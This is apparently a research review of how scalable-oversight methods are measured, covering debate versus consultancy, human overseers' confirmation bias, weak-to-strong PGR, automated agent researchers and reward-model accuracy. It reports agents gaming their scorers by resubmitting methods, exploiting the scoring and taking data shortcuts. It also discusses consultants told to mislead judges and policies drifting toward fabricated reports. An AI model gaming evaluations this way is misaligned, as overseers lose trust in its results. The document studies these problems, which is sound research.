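The measure can be applied to a judge who gives only yes-or-no verdicts by treating approval as the reward. In the invented example, consultancy approves 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a difference of 15 points. For debate the difference is 35 points. If half the answers are wrong, then

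accuracy = 50% + half the difference in approval

With such verdicts, forcing the consultant to be wrong half the time ranks protocols by how much they reward honesty. This is a reasonable test for a lab that wants to know what its training encourages. A lab that only wants correct labels for a model that is usually right needs to know each protocol's accuracy at the model's real error rate, where the protocol that ranked lower on honesty can be more accurate.

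In their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school maths problems, one judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a version of the measure with a maximum value of 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37–1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28–0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but its lead over a judge working alone was small. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the agent makes the judge easier to manipulate. That conclusion may be too strong, because they also gave the consultant different instructions, including that its sole goal was to convince the judge. In other experiments, letting the judge ask questions made little difference. The measure also depends on how well a model can lie on command, so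 a model that lies badly makes any protocol look safer than it is.

Scoring judges on confidence as well as accuracy can change the result again. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by a score that penalises confident mistakes and long sessions. A judge who flipped a coin at the start would have scored −1. Debates between people did better, averaging −0.89, but consultancy and both protocols with GPT-4 did worse, averaging between −1.16 and −1.24, although their judges were right 74–80% of the time.

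### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Jiang and colleagues had models try to agree instead of competing. Two models first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and tries to find the crux, meaning the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have had five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

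| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Always following the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and the difference was significant in eight. But for the first pair of models, it did worse than showing the judge two independent sets of arguments. It also did worse than always following the better model, which a lab could do only if it knew which model was better. When Jiang and colleagues varied the judge for this pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and trailed it by about 3 points with stronger ones.

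The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The protocol's accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from the two models, as with OpenTrust. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth. If both had the same reason to mislead the judge, they could agree on a false answer and the judge would probably accept it. Disagreement resolution may therefore be a poor way to find out whether models are honest, even when it works well for getting answers from honest ones.

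### Confirmation bias in human overseers

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the model would have given on its own, but in practice an overseer usually starts by reading the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues tested how reading the model's answer first affects people who know that the model is usually right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a chatbot that was right on three of them. Their accuracy rose from 55% before talking to it to 71% afterwards, but accepting its answer every time would have given 75%. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference wasn't significant. Those who read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. They did worse overall on a measure that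 also counts confidence, because the other group trusted the model more and it was usually right.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. The 106 participants saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

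The online research raised people's confidence even in wrong answers, though by less than in right ones. This happened even among participants who were offered a bonus of $15 per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Similarly, someone checking a research report might trust its conclusion more after confirming that all its citations exist, even if the error is in the statistics.

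Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and two scored below 60%. Seeing the model's answer may have moved everyone's accuracy closer to the model's, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best, but a group of ten is too small to establish this.

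As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had outperformed simply having a modern frontier model argue for the answer it prefers. Elasky and colleagues have since found such an advantage with model judges in three pairings. To test whether debate would help its staff, a lab should let them read the agent's report before the debate, as they would in practice, and compare their verdicts with those of a judge who approves every report.

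## What does weak-to-strong performance measure, and can it be used to select methods?

A lab that can't improve its labels can still train a model on them and hope that the model ends up more accurate than the labels. Weak-to-strong experiments test this by training a stronger model on labels from a small model, which stands in for the overseer. They measure how much of the accuracy lost to the small model's mistakes the stronger model recovers. This measure can rank training methods on a task with known answers, but it depends on those answers at every step, including some where researchers easily overlook the dependence.

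### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the design at OpenAI, using GPT-4 and smaller models of the same family. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

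The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 65% and the ceiling model 70%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 5/10, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels gets 1.

Flawed labels can be enough because a large model has probably learned most of the skill already, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. In the experiments, students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. The largest students often had a PGR above 0.5 on the 22 language benchmarks, but the PGR was usually about 0.1 on reward modelling for ChatGPT.

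Burns and colleagues also tried to improve on plain training, and a different method won in each setting. On the language benchmarks, it was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for standing by its own best guess:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own guess

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On chess puzzles, the best method was to train a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the previous model. This chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, the best method was to train the student first on the text of the conversations, without preference labels.

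### How much one point of accuracy matters

PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so it magnifies measurement errors. In the example, overestimating the student's score by one point raises PGR from 0.5 to 0.6. If the ceiling were 62% instead of 70%, the same error would raise PGR by 0.5.

A gap of about ten points between supervisor and ceiling is realistic. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the scores of a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter ceiling model differed by 9.6, 11.0 and 10.6 points on three tasks. On a 500-question test, the score of a student with 65% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1 points. With a ten-point gap, that gives PGR a standard error of about 0.21, before counting noise in the other two scores. Reducing this to 0.1 takes about 2,300 questions.

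### When PGR and accuracy rank methods differently

On a single task with one supervisor and one ceiling, PGR ranks methods in the same order as accuracy because it subtracts the same number from every student's score and divides by the same positive number. An error in the supervisor's or the ceiling's score therefore changes the PGR values but not the ranking, as long as the measured gap stays positive.

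Averaging over several tasks can reverse the ranking of methods. In this invented example, the supervisor is right 60% of the time on both tasks, and the ceiling is 80% on the first and 62% on the second.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average accuracy | Average PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70% (PGR 0.50) | 60.5% (PGR 0.25) | 65.3% | 0.38 |
| Method B | 66% (PGR 0.30) | 61.5% (PGR 0.75) | 63.8% | 0.53 |

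Method A's lead of four points on the first task raises its PGR there by 0.2 relative to B's, while B's lead of one point on the second task raises its PGR by 0.5 relative to A's. If B's score on the second task were one point too high, that error alone would have put B ahead. Burns and colleagues reported the median over their language tasks, which limits the influence of a few tasks with tiny gaps. A lab could also add up the gains on all tasks and divide by the sum of the gaps. That gives A 0.48 and B 0.34, which ranks them in the same order as average accuracy does.

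PGR can also mislead when a method changes the ceiling. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, and an extra training step raises the student from 65% to 66% and the ceiling from 70% to 74%. PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.43 even though the student improved. When Burns and colleagues tested the extra training on conversations, they recomputed the ceiling to include it, and PGR still rose by 0.1 to 0.2.

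The most important case for a lab is choosing between supervisors. Suppose one judge is right 60% of the time and its student 65%. A second judge is right 66% of the time and its student 67%. With a ceiling of 70%, the first judge has a PGR of 0.5 and the second only 0.25, although the second produces the better student. PGR measures how much a student improves on its supervisor, so a lab choosing between supervisors should compare the students' accuracy instead.

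Even for a fixed student, PGR depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places, and PGR varied widely between them. If the errors were random, the student could ignore them. At the other extreme, they wrote the supervisor's guess into every question so that the student could copy it, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. Future models will probably be good at predicting what a human rater would say, so a PGR measured with a small model as supervisor may overstate what human supervisors would achieve.

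### Where ground truth enters unnoticed

Researchers can train the student on weak labels alone and still use correct labels to decide when to stop training, which settings to use and which method to report. A lab without correct labels couldn't make those decisions the same way, so the reported PGR would overstate what that lab could achieve.

Early stopping is the clearest case. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its true accuracy rise and then fall within one pass through the training data, because it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Using correct labels to choose when to stop raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15 over training to the end and by about 0.10 over stopping based on weak labels. On reward modelling it added about 0.05. They called this "cheating" and kept it out of their main results, where they used held-out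 weak labels to choose when to stop on the language tasks and didn't stop early on the other two kinds of task. But a team that used correct labels this way could gain 0.1 in PGR over a team that didn't, without having a better method.

Later theory explains why it matters when training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a supervisor that can learn only some of the signs that identify a category. For example, it might recognise dogs by their faces and guess when a picture shows only a tail. Many pictures show both, so the student can learn from them that tails also mean dogs. With enough data, the student reaches almost perfect accuracy early in training, while its predictions still differ from many of its training labels. In the paper's experiments, training the student until it reproduced every label raised its error again, nearly to the supervisor's level.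 A lab that waited for the student to fit every label would therefore stop training too late.

Stopping early doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, within a statistical framework, that brief training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth as the data grow. The original model and the weak labels are both biased, and mixing them generally doesn't cancel the biases. Toner and Storkey proved that held-out weak labels can safely be used to decide when to stop if the errors in the labels are random, but a small model's errors follow patterns that a student can learn.

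Tuning is harder to keep independent of ground truth. Burns and colleagues state that they checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods. To limit its influence, they held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks, and tuned settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. This helps protect those settings, but the confidence loss also depends on ground truth. It assumes that half of the answers in each batch are "yes", which was true because the researchers had used the correct labels to balance the datasets. The assumption made little difference in most cases but helped considerably in a few. For other data, they suggest estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions.

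Researchers also use ground truth to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues report a dozen or so other ideas that helped little or not at all, and they could only tell which ideas worked by scoring them against correct answers. A lab with research reports that nobody can grade wouldn't know whether to use the confidence loss, the chain of models or neither.

### What a lab could use instead

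Li and Cai construct a case where the lab cannot choose between two supervisors using data without correct labels. There are two possible truths, and every unlabelled observation is the same under both, including the predictions of any student the lab trains. The squared errors are as follows.

| | First truth | Second truth |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
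| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

If the first truth holds, the lab should train on supervisor 1, and if the second holds, on supervisor 2. The lab can learn which case it is in from a few correct labels, but not from more unlabelled data or more trained students. Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to weight the supervisors well depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student's internal representation. Their proof covers students whose predictions are linear in the labels, so it doesn't strictly apply to a language model that the lab retrains in full.

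Burns and colleagues suggest properties that a good student should have and that a lab might measure without ground truth. The student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong and answer consistently when a question is rephrased. These checks can rule out some bad students. For example, a student that agrees with its supervisor on every case has a PGR of zero. But a student that holds the same false belief under every phrasing would pass the consistency test, and a student that answers at random would also disagree with its supervisor.

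It is more dependable to buy some correct labels and count all of them as a cost, including those used for stopping and tuning. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, do this for language tasks like those of Burns and colleagues. They assume that a correct label costs ten times as much as a weak one, and train the student first on weak labels and then on correct ones. Buying only weak labels worked best when the budget could cover at most 64 correct labels. A mixture worked best with a budget worth 256 to 512 correct labels, and correct labels alone worked best with a budget worth a few thousand. The confidence loss, which a lab might have picked for its PGR in the original experiments, brought no clear benefit at any budget.

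Choosing between similar methods also requires correct labels, about 2,100 in the earlier example with accuracies of 80% and 82%. A lab that can't get that many can develop a method on tasks with known answers, fix every setting in advance and then use it on tasks without them. The method may not work there. Two experiments with automated researchers give some evidence about the first step, which is whether a method transfers from one set of checkable tasks to another.

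### What happened when agents searched for the highest PGR

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that looked for better weak-to-strong methods. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had 4 billion parameters, eight times as many as the supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The tasks were to decide which of two chat answers people prefer, whether a solution to a maths problem is right, and whether a program is right. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, shared their findings and sent their predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

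Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, with a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

Part of that difference may arise because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn something about the hidden test labels from each score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents exploited the scoring or found shortcuts in the data that bypassed the supervisor. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one, which adds to the winner's curse. Limiting submissions suppressed this only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic states that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

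The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on the maths and coding data, which the search had not used. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still about twice the human baseline. Its gain therefore can't have been mostly luck or overfitting to the chat data. The second idea had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but did worse than no method on code. It relied on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code. The researchers allowed themselves to tune each idea's settings on the new tasks, however, so even these scores may partly reflect selection.

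The last test used a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and a dataset of preferences between chat answers. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original chat data, well short of 0.97.

That method first prompts the untrained student in several ways to find out which answer it prefers. It then estimates how far to trust each of the supervisor's labels, and combines the label with the student's preference into a probability that the label is right. The student trains on these probabilities, and the procedure repeats with the improved student. If the student has no clear preference at the start, the method has little to correct the supervisor's labels with. Wen and colleagues found that this was the bottleneck when the method failed on the production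 data. They suspect that they asked for the preference in the wrong way, since they had the model answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning first. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models on which the agents found them.

### A search over several benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a follow-up with a different goal. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and following instructions hidden in a document. This isn't weak-to-strong training, but the score resembles PGR:

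share of gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

The researchers accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90%, so the gap between its score and 100% was always more than ten points. For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, while one that closes 50% on all three gets 50%.

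The two studies also differ in what they kept out of the search.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents searched on | PGR on one chat task | Three to five benchmarks per failure |
| Agents saw test labels | No, but unlimited scoring | No |
| Used to pick the final method | The same PGR | One hidden benchmark, applied to the leading methods |
| Kept out of the search | Maths, code, a production model | Audits in conversations, larger models |
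| Result | Best idea worked on maths and code, and a related test on the production model failed | Safer than the untrained model in almost all audits, at both sizes |

For the audits, Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, generates a new scenario and exchanges messages with the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Because they had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they treat it as validation data and the audit as the real test. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is stronger evidence than a high score on the search benchmarks, though the audit has limits, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

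The standard for success was also lower than in April, because beating an untrained model is easier than nearly matching one trained on correct labels. The larger models still had at most 14 billion parameters. Training also reduced the ability to follow instructions for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged other abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

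Searching on several benchmarks seems to have mattered. One team searched on a single test of hidden instructions, and its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On three other tests of the same failure, the method closed −12%, 2% and 69% of the gap. A lab that had held out only the last of these would have thought the method generalized. Three more teams each searched on a single benchmark of resistance to harmful requests. All of them improved on their own benchmark, but on three unused benchmarks their best methods' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

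Even with several benchmarks, the score was a poor guide to the order of the best methods. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for two failures. A lower audit score indicates a safer method.

| | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
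| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, and on deception the top-scoring method was no better than the middle one. With four methods per failure, we can't tell whether gains stop in the upper half or only become too small to detect. But the result suggests that a lab should send several good methods to an independent test instead of only the top-scoring one.

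The agents again tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score. Only one of the flagged methods reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a final choice.

A further trial used a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and made the Petri audit the target of the search. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on the model and kept the one with the best Petri score. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Because the agent chose the data by its Petri score, the 65% is a search score, like the 0.97 in April.

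## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually choose between reward models by their ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Ranking accuracy predicts fairly well how good a reward model is at picking the best of several finished answers. It predicts much less well which reward model will train the best policy, although it does identify very bad reward models.

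In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the lab keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, whereas training uses the scores to change it, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those in the benchmark.

### How rare errors become common

Suppose 89% of an agent's research reports are ordinary, 10% are excellent, and 1% look excellent but rest on fabricated data. A reward model gives these three kinds scores of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. It scores an excellent report above a random report of another kind 98.9% of the time, because only one in 90 of the others is fabricated.

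During training, labs usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If λ is the weight of this penalty, the policy that does best overall gives each report a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / λ)

The smaller λ is, the more the reward model's scores matter.

| 1/λ | Ordinary | Excellent | Fabricated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original policy) | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.12 |
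| 1 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 2% | 15% | 82% | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 93% | 1.93 |

The share of excellent reports more than triples and then falls below its starting level, while the average score keeps rising. When 1/λ is 4, the unchanged reward model would get only about 3% of the same comparisons right on the new policy's reports.

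Best-of-N sampling is less exposed to this problem when N is small. With 16 reports from the original policy, the reward model would pick an excellent one 70% of the time and a fabricated one 15% of the time. With 100 reports, it would pick a fabricated one 63% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores peaked and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in true score closely followed the formula

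gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the original, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The peak was higher for larger reward models.

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easily a policy exploits them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter policy, each with a different reward model. The reward models' accuracies on HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, were 74.1% and 74.7%. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with the first reward model and collapsed with the second.

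*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a milder case. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable and the results were better.

### Correct order, weak signal

Ranking accuracy also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three reports, and two reward models score them as follows.

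| | Worst | Middle | Best | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Narrow scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 |
| Wide scores | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each report, training changes that number at a rate of

push = probability × (score − average score)

The push towards the best report is 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003, with the narrow scores and 1/3 × 0.63, or 0.21, with the wide ones, which is about 63 times as large. At first, the wide scores raise the average true quality 45 times as fast, even though they rank the worst report above the middle one.

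Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so the narrow scores work better for it. If the policy writes two reports and the lab keeps the one with the higher score, the kept report's true quality averages 0.72 with the narrow scores and 0.61 with the wide ones.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's own answers to a question. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

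(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can have a variance arbitrarily close to zero. The variance also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

### What rescaling the scores changes

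Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without adding any information, so labs usually rescale the scores before training. GRPO, a common training algorithm, takes the scores of the answers to one question, subtracts their average from each and divides by their standard deviation. The narrow scores in the example then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same values the true qualities would become. The wide scores become −0.59, −0.82 and 1.41. After rescaling, true quality rises about 22% faster with the narrow scores than with the wide ones, so the more accurate reward model is also the better one for training.

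If the lab instead rescales the scores over a whole batch of questions, the problem can remain. Most of the spread in the scores may come from differences between questions, for example if the reward model gives high scores to every answer to an easy question. That spread doesn't help, because training compares answers to the same question. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale, and the reward variance still ranged from 0.11 to 0.63.

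Rescaling within each question has a drawback too, because it magnifies tiny and possibly meaningless score differences when three reports are almost equally good. It also can't distinguish between reports with tied scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that model judges asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 tend to give several answers to the same question the same rating.

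Razin and colleagues tested their theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. They made the sixth from ArmoRM by moving its scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance.

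After one pass through the training questions, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the flawed reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from flawed reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall.

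The five ordinary reward models show how a standard benchmark can mislead. The model trained only on other models' answers was the most accurate on such answers, at 76%, but only 59% accurate on pairs written by the policy. The model trained only on the policy's answers was 63% accurate on other models' answers and 66% on the policy's, and its reward variance was twice as high. Benchmarks usually contain other models' answers, so a lab relying on a benchmark would have picked the first model.

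### When a wrong score helps

Some errors speed up training even after rescaling. In a simulation by Shang and colleagues, the policy writes the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and bad ones the other 45%. The true rewards for these answers are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is 0. By the formula above, training on the true rewards gives the best answer a push of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one a push of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and gets stuck there for a long time.

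If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The push is then 0.095 for the best answer and −0.05 for the mediocre one, and the policy moves directly to the best. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The low score would reduce ranking accuracy wherever it put the mediocre answer level with or below a bad one.

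This matters for rubrics, because a report that meets the easy criteria and fails the hard ones still earns partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions. Each answer had to begin with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. When they gave half a point for each instruction, the model learned only the easier one. When they rewarded only answers that followed both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest. When the model started out about equally likely to follow each instruction, both ways of scoring tended to work.

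### Why the experiments disagree

Several teams have checked whether benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N sampling or training. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,865 questions, most of which test whether the reward model can pick the one right answer from four. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can identify a particular user's preferences. The table also includes the experiments by Razin, Shang and Lai.

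| Experiment | Reward models | Stand-in for the truth | Use | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Seven standard tests | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Nine standard tests | Training | 0.72 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, with each of four policies | ArmoRM | Training | −0.89 to 0.18 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Eight standard tests | Training | 0.37 |
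| Razin and colleagues | 6 | ArmoRM | Training | −0.51 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Model judge with each user's criteria | Best of 16 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Model judge with each user's criteria | Training | 0.37 |

The correlation of 0.72 and those ranging from −0.89 to 0.18 are calculated from the teams' published scores. The correlations for Shang and Ma use ranks, and the others use the scores themselves.

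The correlation of 0.87 is the best supported, since it rests on 113 reward models. It applies to a fairly weak policy, which Malik and colleagues chose deliberately. Stronger policies got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

The correlation of 0.72 for training depends on three reward models that the researchers deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preferences. Across the other 14, the correlation is −0.72. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of all 17 at picking from 16 samples and the third worst at training a policy. The policy it trained averaged 54.5 on the tests, compared with 54.1 before training and 60.7 for the best policy.

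Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The policy was a version of Tulu 3, while the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different descendant of the same base model. Those three produced policies that averaged 54.5 to 56.4. Nine reward models built on Tulu 3 and trained on similar questions produced policies that averaged 59.5 to 60.7, although their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. Two others built on Tulu 3 but trained on different questions came in between. The team therefore advises labs to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model as it is.

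However, a reward model doesn't always need to share the policy's lineage. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best reward model for a Qwen policy was built on Llama, and the best one for an OLMo policy came from the InternLM family. The evidence for a lineage effect also comes from three reward models and one policy.

Malik and colleagues' results in the table may also understate the damage from over-optimisation. For each reward model, they report the best policy saved during training across a variety of settings. If a policy improved and then collapsed, its reported score would be the peak, but a lab that can't observe quality wouldn't know to stop training there.

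### Choosing a reward model for a particular policy

Shang and colleagues provide the most direct test of choosing a reward model by its accuracy. They trained four small policies with the same 13 reward models and measured how much of the best possible gain a lab would lose by picking the most accurate one. They also tried a harm-aware version of accuracy, which counts a wrong ranking as an error only if the worse answer scores at least as high as the policy's average answer. Answers below that average generally lose probability anyway.

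The first two columns use questions from RewardBench 2, with ArmoRM deciding which answers are better. The last two use questions from the training set.

| Policy | Rank correlation, RewardBench 2 | Regret, RewardBench 2 | Regret, training questions | Regret, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.24 | 28% | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.40 | 24% | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.89 | 25% | 16% | 22% |
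| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.18 | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Testing on the training questions reduced the regret for every policy. Choosing by the harm-aware measure picked out the best reward model for both Llama policies but led to a worse choice for OLMo. Even on the training questions, no version of accuracy had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gains. These runs rescaled scores over each batch. The team reports similar results with GRPO, which rescales them within each question, so that change doesn't seem to make accuracy reliable.

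Average regret also hides rare, severe failures. One small InternLM reward model ordered 83% of the pairs from the training set correctly and was the best of the 13 reward models for the OLMo policy. But after the Llama 1B policy was trained with the same reward model, a GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's only 0.9% of the time. A lab could detect a failure like this by reading a few answers, but no benchmark score calculated without the policy could have predicted both results.

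The evidence is more encouraging for benchmarks that are close to the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared policies trained with 17 reward models. Reward model accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

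### Right for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also rank the right answer higher for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who is upset about a failed presentation. The better reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points. If the reward model scores it higher because of the bullet points, it ranks the pair correctly, but a policy trained on its scores may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

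To detect this, the team studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and judged whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. The score is the share of pairs on which both the choice and the reasoning are right. On HelpSteer3, the reward model that caused the collapse gave wrong reasoning for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the one that improved the policy.

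Across seven reward models, the new score correlated at 0.95 with the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. Most of this difference comes from the single collapsed run, without which the correlations are 0.90 and 0.81. The new score is therefore promising as a warning of collapse, but the remaining six runs are too few to show that it ranks working reward models better than accuracy does. The score also relies on Gemini's explanations, so it could miss any error that Gemini shares with the reward model.

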